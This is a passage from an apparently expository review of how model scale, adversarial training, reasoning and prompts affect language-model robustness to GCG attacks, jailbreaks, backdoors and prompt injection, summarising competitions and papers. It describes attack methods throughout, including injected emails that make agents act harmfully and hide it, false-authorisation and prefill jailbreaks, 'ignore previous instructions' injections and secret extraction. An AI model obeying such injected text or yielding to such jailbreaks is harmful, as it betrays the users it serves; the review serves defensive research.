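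The first round therefore used 200 attacked examples and 800 ordinary ones. From the fourth round on, each round used 800 attacked examples and 200 ordinary ones. The ordinary examples were there to keep the model from forgetting its original task. Once the pool of attacked examples exceeded 800, the draw favoured recent ones and those on which the model did worst. The researchers also increased GCG from 8 steps to 64 during training, because a partly trained model soon withstood the weaker version.

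On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate.

Adversarial training also took little computation compared with pretraining. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of Pythia's pretraining computation on each email succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. The same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, about ten times as much as attacking a single email. A 50-fold increase in model size had made the spam classifier worse.

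### What larger models gain from the training

Larger models gained more from adversarial training in one respect, as the image results suggested they would. They needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation on a larger model that the total was still higher. A large model that started out more robust kept its lead during training but didn't extend it.

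The training schedule may partly explain why larger models needed fewer examples. To keep the computation similar, the researchers trained the largest Pythia model for five rounds and the smallest for 60, and they strengthened the attack gradually over each model's schedule. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks, while the smallest was training against attacks of about 13 steps. In the preliminary report, models of up to a billion parameters all had the same number of rounds, and the larger ones still learned faster. The advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. It would matter most to a developer who pays people to find attacks, because each example is then expensive.

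In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public Pythia data using a preregistered method. The adversarial training computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times larger takes ten times as much computation, so adversarial training's share of the total shrinks as models grow.

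That is good news for developers who train against attacks, but extending the trend to today's largest models would be risky. Canale proves that if the total work is a sum of several power laws, a fit on small models underestimates how fast the work grows later. For example, one kind of weakness might be rare in small models, and so barely affect the fit, but take more and more work to fix as models grow. Canale also notes that the training recipe varied with model size.

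Robustness carried over well to some new attacks. Models trained on 64 steps of GCG also resisted 128 steps, and models of all sizes became more robust to BEAST, which is weaker than GCG. Training on the weakest attack, random tokens, helped less. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. The preliminary report had found this kind of transfer only in larger models, so neither result reliably shows how model size affects it.

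Size had a clearer benefit when the attacker moved the string. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers on strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. But when the string came at the very start, no model resisted reliably, whatever its size. (The researchers ran this last test with only one random seed because it was expensive.)

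The classifiers seem to have learned a narrower rule than a person would, such as discounting odd text near the end of an email, and larger models applied that rule a little more broadly. A person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end would also ignore it at the beginning. The classifiers' narrowness resembles KataGo's trouble with slightly different rings, except that the larger classifiers handled a small change.

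Canale also ran a small experiment on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove a planted backdoor from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger left the backdoor working at four of the five sizes. A planted backdoor is an artificial weakness, but here too, training worked much better when the trainer knew what the problem was.

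### When both sides spend more

Both attackers and defenders can buy more computation. To compare them, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2% and measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach it after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie close to a line. If *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* is the computation the attacker needs, then

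$$A=kD^{\,s}$$

where *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence budget doubles the attacker's cost, so the success rate stays at 2% if both sides double their spending. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the defence budget multiplies the attacker's cost by only √2, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubles their budget will then succeed more than 2% of the time. To double the attacker's cost, the developer would have to spend four times as much.

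Every slope in the study was below 1, and the defender did even worse when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not included. Gleave had said in his talk that the computation needed for an attack grew in proportion to the computation used for defence, a slope of about 1, so the published results are less favourable to defenders. He also said that defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack.

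This comparison is between the total compute used to defend a model and the compute used to attack a single input. A developer runs adversarial training once, while an attacker has to run the attack again for each new email, though one success may be enough. GCG also requires access to the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant usually doesn't have. A slope below 1 means that a developer can't keep up with growing attack compute just by increasing adversarial training compute at the same rate, but it doesn't mean that attackers will win in practice.

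A larger model can change this, because the height *k* of the line also matters. In the hypothetical case with a slope of 0.5, if a developer uses 100 times as much compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs 10 times as much compute. If the developer also switches to a larger model whose line is 20 times higher, the attacker needs 200 times as much, which exceeds the 100-fold increase in the developer's compute.

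In the study, the balance between attack and defence shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues predict that if this continues, large enough models with adversarial training will eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but their evidence comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters. Some of the shift occurs because each attempt against a larger model takes more compute. Gleave also pointed out in his talk that larger models are more valuable targets, so attackers will be willing to pay more.

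### Chat models and later tests

Unlike the classifiers, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 resisted GCG more often at each larger size when given harmful questions they had refused before the attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers hadn't. In their view, larger models learn more from the same safety examples, just as they learned more from each round of adversarial training.

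That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't include chat models without safety training, so it can't rule out other explanations. Larger models may understand harmful requests better. Before the attack, the smallest model refused 56% of these requests and the largest refused 98%. It would also help to know whether Qwen2.5's safety training included attacks. If it didn't, the result would support latent resistance, because ordinary post-training would have brought out more robustness in more capable models.

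The steady improvement also depends on the type of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat models against GCG and against ready-made templates, such as role-play and encoded requests. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten tries and how many trillion arithmetic operations it took to reach a 50% success rate.

| Parameters | GCG success | GCG operations (trillions) | Template success | Template operations (trillions) |
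|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but much of the increase is because the largest model was about 15 times the size and so took more compute to run. Templates still took little compute and nearly always worked, so the larger model's advantage against GCG gives little protection in practice. This is a problem for the argument from pretraining, because role-play is much closer to ordinary human writing than gibberish is, yet greater size helped less against role-play.

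*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) tested Vicuna chat models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters before and after adversarial training, using three automated attacks, including GCG. It reports that attack success against the original models rose with size. After several rounds in which an attacking model and the defended model trained against each other, attack success was near 10% at all three sizes. This matches the pattern in the spam classifiers, and the test is closer to real use because these models write answers instead of choosing labels.

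Post-training can also raise or lower robustness without changing the model's size. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the later stages of post-training raised the success rate of template attacks on Tulu 3 from 50% to 90%. They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on attacks written in natural language. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. But the training made the model easier to break with GCG, a different kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

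Comparisons between model sizes can also mislead when the attacker stays the same. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate human attackers across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models were also better attackers. A new model may therefore look robust against a less capable attacker and lose much of that robustness once attackers use a model as capable as the target.

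Models that score text are another check, because it is easy to tell when an attack on them has worked. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three reward models, which score an assistant's answers during its training. As far as they knew, none had received adversarial training. They used gradients to swap tokens in a bad answer until it outscored a good one. This worked on 86% of bad answers with the 1-billion-parameter model, 68% with the 3-billion and 88% with the 8-billion, so the largest model was no more robust than the smallest.

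They also trained rerankers, small models that sort search results by relevance, against different attacks. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded after each kind of training. For token swaps, it also gives the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Training | Token swaps | Average steps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
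| Token swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Four methods combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on token swaps did not improve resistance to inserted sentences, and training on inserted text did not improve resistance to token swaps. Combining the methods gave most of the benefit of each, and the combined model also ranked ordinary search results slightly better than the original. A developer who knows which kinds of attack to expect can train against several at once, but these results give little reason to expect protection against kinds left out of training.

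The high success rates for token swaps partly reflect a very persistent attacker. Tamber and colleagues found that a less persistent attacker can make adversarial training look much more effective. They trained a search model to resist simple edits such as misspellings, then looked for edits that would still fool it. A moderate search for such edits succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the model without this training. A longer and wider search succeeded 78% of the time, compared with nearly 100%.

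## Capability or training recipe: how deployed models compare

Most of the models in those experiments were small. Companies sell far more capable ones, and anyone with access can test the default claim by attacking several companies' models in the same way. Explaining the result is much harder, because the models differ in size, pretraining data and post-training at once, and developers disclose little about any of these.

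Contrary to the default claim, Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to jailbreak.

### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* provides newer evidence, with results for each of 13 models from 2025. It reports on a competition organised by Gray Swan, in which 464 attackers faced 41 scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The attackers controlled one piece of the material the agent read, such as an email or a code comment, and could see the whole conversation before writing the injection.

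To succeed, attackers had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent was checking for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers had companies switch off their external filters, so the results describe the models themselves. Real attackers usually know much less about the conversation, so a single injection would probably succeed less often.

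Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. The Claude and GPT models were clearly more robust than the rest.

The organisers compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could make models much more robust or slightly less robust. Attack success rates also differed between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

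Capability seems to help more within a model family. The attack success rate was 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

But part of the difference between the Claude models comes from the rule that an attack counts as successful only if the model's reply hides it. After taking the harmful action, Haiku hid the attack 41.9% of the time, Sonnet 37.1% and Opus 23.7%. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that the three models took the harmful action in 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts. These estimates are approximate because a few scenarios used only one of the two tests. Opus was therefore somewhat harder to hijack than Haiku, and much less likely to hide the attack afterwards.

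Meta's SecAlign 70B, one of the 13 models, had been trained specifically to resist prompt injections but still did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Successful attacks on it became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and kept using it. Training against injections therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be as hard to attack as its competitors, though it may still help. Anthropic also trains Claude on injections, with much better results.

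### The same attacks on every model

Participants could choose which model to attack, so some models may have faced better attacks than others. To compare them more evenly, the organisers took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded at least once and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Models that can't read images faced 2,449. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% against Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the least resistant.

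Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's task as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These results suggest that models from different companies share some weaknesses, and that the robust models no longer have the ones that are easiest to exploit.

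The rerun also included a small test of whether reasoning helps. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 when it reasoned before acting and 35% of the time against a version that didn't. The true gap may be larger, because the set included attacks that had already succeeded against the reasoning version. However, the two versions may also differ in their training. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition even though it also reasoned before acting.

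Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, did much better than its predecessor, with a rate of 16%. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the set included attacks written for Gemini 2.5 Pro but none for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Agents at a command line

A second large comparison found a similar correlation but a rather different ranking. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 command-line jobs, such as debugging and deploying software. They planted 56 malicious instructions in files, file names and program output. They ran each combination of model, job and attack once, added no warnings or filters, and did not adapt the attacks to particular models.

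A language model then judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks looked for concrete damage, such as a stolen file. On average, the judge found influence in 19.6% of runs and the checks found damage in 15.4%. The correlation between the rate of influence and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. The plot covers only 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable.

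The table shows eight of the models, ordered by how many jobs they completed when nobody attacked them.

| Model | Jobs completed without an attack | Attacked runs with influence | Attacked runs with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
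| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

The last three models were equally good at the jobs, but the share of runs that an injection influenced ranged from 12.6% to 41.9%. GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as GPT-5-Nano, a smaller and less capable model. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the job. It carried out the instruction and then finished the user's work, completing 94.3% of jobs under attack. Following every instruction in a project's files makes an agent useful, but it also makes the agent vulnerable if an attacker can add instructions to those files.

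Model size had no consistent effect either. The larger Llama and Gemma models were more robust than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 32B was more vulnerable than Qwen2.5 14B (25.7% versus 20.9%).

A weak model may avoid causing damage only because it can't do what the attacker wants. Comparing influence with damage helps to separate this from real resistance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's damage rate was less than half its influence rate, while GPT-5's two rates were almost equal. Across the 18 models with complete figures, the share of jobs completed has almost no correlation with influence (about 0.07) but a moderate positive one with damage (about 0.46). So incompetence probably protects weak models from some of the consequences of an attack, although it doesn't stop them from being misled. However, in a comparison with human judgements, the single judge tended to miss successful attacks, which may be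 why GPT-5.4 has more damage than influence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of influence, 3.2%, but that figure is misleading. A spending limit cut off many of its runs before they finished, and the automatic checks found damage in 11.4%.

GPT-5 was among the more robust models in the Gray Swan competition but the fourth most vulnerable in *INFUSE*, so a model's rank depends heavily on the test. One reason may be the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools, and only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, since a successful attack can fail when repeated even in the same setup.

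### Models and the filters around them

Fairly simple jailbreaks can still defeat a highly capable model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's official service. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three kinds of jailbreak then succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain:

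- A jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for an older DeepSeek model worked without any changes. An attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it.
- A false claim to special authorisation took about 45 minutes to develop.
- A prefill attack took about 150 minutes.

The jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This is strong evidence against the claim that pretraining produces resistance by default, especially because false authority is such an old theme in human writing that the pretraining data surely included many impostors. The model had also learned to refuse plainly harmful requests, but it still complied when someone claimed to have permission.

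Two months later, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four deployed systems, using several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, though a skilled attacker could probably do it for less.

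These prices are for whole systems, including the filters that check requests and replies, so they can't show how robust the models are on their own. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which measured refusals by the models themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Since Sol alone failed to refuse about two fifths of the requests, its filters probably account for much of its result in FAR.AI's test, though the two tests used different attacks. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new training techniques, not greater capability.

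Anthropic sells one model in two configurations. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same underlying model, offered to approved organisations. A jailbreak could therefore fail against Fable and succeed against Mythos, although the two are equally capable.

When an attack fails, an outsider may not know what stopped it. The security company Reco found that Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received nearly identical safety scores, but Opus's refusals usually included an explanation, while 61% of Fable's responses were empty. An empty response could come from the model or from a filter that blocked its answer.

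### Changes from one model to the next

Developers' own tests show rapid improvement against prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as it operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned before acting. VentureBeat reports that without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

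Those last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's later test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in only one. If the two tests were about equally hard, Opus 5 without filters was much more robust than the older model with them.

The improvement has not been uniform, though. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. For coding, the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 when an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, Mythos Preview presumably resisted coding attacks better than Mythos 5.

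A model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved the company's best result yet on the injection benchmark, but accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

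That makes it hard to attribute the better benchmark result to capability, because a model that understands manipulation better in general should also be harder to fool with false authority. Training against injections would explain the pattern more easily. Gray Swan also gives companies the attacks that participants used on their models, for robustness research, so those models may improve on this kind of test in particular.

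Results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against its own automated attacker, were also uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks placed directly in the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

### What could explain the differences between families

At least four things could make one company's models look more robust than another's: attackers may have tried less hard against them, the models may have been unable to do what the attackers wanted, they may be more capable, or their developer may have trained them better.

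Attacker effort can't explain the largest gaps between models in the Gray Swan competition. Participants saw the models under random names, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates had no clear relationship with the number of attackers. Opus 4.5 was also far more resistant than the other models when all of them faced the same attacks. Effort may explain some smaller differences, since a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successful attacks.

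Incompetence is also a poor explanation for why the most robust models resist attacks. Opus 4.5 is more capable than Haiku 4.5 and was harder to attack. In the command-line tests, GPT-5.4 completed as many jobs as GPT-5, but attacks influenced it about half as often.

It is harder to separate capability from training. The Claude models come closest to holding the training recipe fixed while capability varies, and the more capable ones did resist better. But Anthropic may not train its small and large models in the same way. The opposite comparison, between equally capable models from different companies, shows large differences that capability can't explain. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, and the evidence supports them. (Anthropic proposed the competition and several companies helped to design it, but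 the command-line tests came from a university and also found only a weak relationship with capability.)

A company's training recipe includes both pretraining data and post-training, so this conclusion doesn't favour adversarial training over carefully chosen pretraining data. Published descriptions of training are too vague to settle the matter. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists broad sources of data, such as public web pages and synthetic text, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to produce an assistant with the intended values. The system card's section on training describes no particular method for resisting attacks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful differences in that section. Developers could learn much more than outsiders by attacking copies of a model saved before and after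 each stage of training.

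## More reasoning or a warning in place of adversarial training

Outsiders can test whether a model has latent resistance without knowing how a company trained it. They keep the weights fixed and change only how long the model reasons or what its instructions say. If the same attacks then fail more often, the model had some ability to resist that it wasn't using. In the injected email example, they would check whether the same agent stops sending the resignation letter once it has time to think about who wrote the instruction, or once somebody warns it that emails may contain instructions from strangers.

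Passing this test doesn't show where the ability came from, because the fixed weights also reflect everything the developer did after pretraining. Passing is also only weak evidence that adversarial training is unnecessary, unless the attacker can adapt to the longer reasoning or the new instructions.

### OpenAI's experiments with longer reasoning

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported tests of this kind on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early models that reason at length before they answer. They asked the models for more or less reasoning, gave them no information about the attacks, and did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

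Many of the tests used arithmetic, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The model received an addition, a multiplication or a harder maths problem, together with a marked block of text that its instructions told it to ignore. The attacker could write anything inside that block. The aim was to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. The researchers tried three attacks:

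- A many-shot attack filled the block with examples of the answer the attacker wanted.
- A second language model wrote an attack, received a description of how it had failed, and tried again up to 25 times.
- An attacker with access to the weights optimised "soft tokens", lists of numbers that go straight into the model in place of words. Ordinary users can't do this.

For any fixed length of many-shot attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. More reasoning also helped against the other two attacks, although attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded at the longest reasoning tested. In a few cases, more reasoning at first made an attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the attacker wants the correct answer multiplied by 7, which a model that barely reasons can't work out.

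The browsing test was closer to real use. The model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the answer and injected instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning, the injections stopped working in most settings.

Results on harmful requests were mixed. Robustness to 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily as the target model reasoned longer. But when an attacking language model could rephrase the requests freely, it soon succeeded however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as harmful. Many of the requests were for information that also has innocent uses, and the attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. The automatic grader might then count an answer as harmful even though it broke none of OpenAI's rules. Even human graders often disagreed about such answers.

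Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. On average they needed 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attackers' work is useful, but the gain is much smaller than the arithmetic results suggest.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt got o1-mini to reason much less, which made many-shot attacks more effective, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every reasoning level except the lowest. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops that an attacker could try to cause on purpose.

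### What extra reasoning can supply

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to behave safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as the user's instructions and the text of a web page.
2. Rules exist about what to allow and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to a particular case, including one unlike anything in its training.

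They say their experiments concern only the fourth condition, and that reasoning doesn't fully solve even that. They compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge. A judge with more time applies a clear law more reliably, but still needs somebody else to write it.

In the arithmetic tasks, the researchers met the first three conditions for the model, because the instructions marked off the attacker's text and told the model to ignore it. An agent reading an inbox usually gets no such help, because the forged instruction is among emails with real requests. The arithmetic results show that reasoning helps a model obey a clear rule under pressure, which is easier than noticing manipulation unprompted. The browsing task left more for the model to work out, but the attacker's order to output an irrelevant word was easy to dismiss. A skilled attacker would write an instruction that seemed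 to belong to the task.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI had trained both models to reason by reinforcement learning and had given them safety training. The tests on harmful requests relied on that safety training, since the models had to know OpenAI's rules already. The lack of adversarial training for these tasks therefore does not show that resistance came from pretraining alone, and OpenAI may also have trained the models on other attacks. Zaremba and colleagues think that more pretraining without adversarial training had brought limited gains in robustness, if any, whereas more reasoning brought clear ones.

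### Open models and exposed reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut off a model's reasoning when it reached the budget and made it answer. If the reasoning ended early, they added the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

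The effect appeared in these models too. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. It resisted about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions at the smaller budget and about 80% at the larger. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain against planted instructions mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. As in OpenAI's arithmetic tasks, the models had a clear rule and used the extra reasoning to apply it.

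Those figures cover only the final answer, but users of open models and some commercial ones can also read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained malicious text, such as the secret. Each extra token of reasoning is another chance for malicious text to appear. If every token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

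Measured this way, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this drop matters less than it seems, because an attacker who plants an instruction usually cares only about what the model finally does. A model may also repeat the instruction in its reasoning just to reject it. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out.

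Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this setup by letting open models write tool calls into their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every injection when it had 100 tokens to reason with but only about 87% when it had 8,000, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make an unsafe call.

Larger models are not always better at recovering when bad text gets into their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1. They started each model's reasoning with a fragment of reasoning about an unrelated question. When asked, most of the models could tell that such text was irrelevant, yet they often continued it anyway. With short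 fragments, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. In 28 of the 30 failures the researchers read from the largest model, it had continued in the style of the fragment. Instructing the models to look for mistakes and correct them changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues then used fragments that contained a harmful question and a jailbreak. In each of three model families, the smallest model resisted best. But when almost the same attack came in the user's message, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones. Outsiders can rarely write directly into a commercial model's reasoning, but a search result or a tool's output may end up there.

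### When reasoning depends on earlier adversarial training

The OpenAI team also tested altered photos, on which reasoning helped much less. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that this is because a model can't apply a rule to an input it can't interpret. They predict that extra reasoning will help more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data.

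To test this, they used three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, the second had an adversarially fine-tuned image network, and the third had adversarial training throughout. They showed each version a photo containing text meant to hijack it, while an attacker altered the pixels to make the hijacking more likely. They then added a written warning that text in the image must not influence the answer. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, so a higher number means the attack was further from working.

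| Adversarial training | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Image network only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning helped only the version with the most adversarial training. In a separate test on altered photos, a newer reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers made its image network more robust with light adversarial fine-tuning.

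For attacks of this kind, reasoning and warnings seem to add to adversarial training but can't replace it. Attacks in plain language may be different, and the explanation from McDonald and colleagues suggests why. A forged email consists of ordinary words and familiar tricks, so pretraining may already have taught a model enough to understand it and reason about it.

### Reasoning switched on and off in newer tests

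Some models let users switch reasoning on or off, which makes it easy to test for latent resistance. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, ran this test on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They replayed each task up to the point where the agent first read the injection, then ran the rest several times with reasoning on and several times with it off.

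| Model | Tasks | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four sets | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Reasoning made two of the five models considerably easier to hijack. (The replayed part of each task came from Qwen3-8B, so the other models were continuing another model's work.)

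Jia and colleagues also measured how much of the outcome was already settled when the agent read the injection. Let *p(s)* be the probability that the agent obeys the injection from a starting point *s*, and let *ȳ* be the average of *p(s)* over all starting points. The settled share is

$$V=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}$$

*V* is 1 if the agent either always or never obeys from each starting point, and 0 if it is equally likely to obey from all of them. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. The starting point therefore determines less of the outcome when the model reasons, and the reasoning can change the outcome in either direction.

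On the banking tasks, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B most against injections that posed as a message from the user, cutting their success rate from 60% to 38%. Against injections that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, the rate fell only from 36% to 29%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the first kind gives the model a conflict to think through, while the second leaves it little to reason about, but they haven't tested this explanation.

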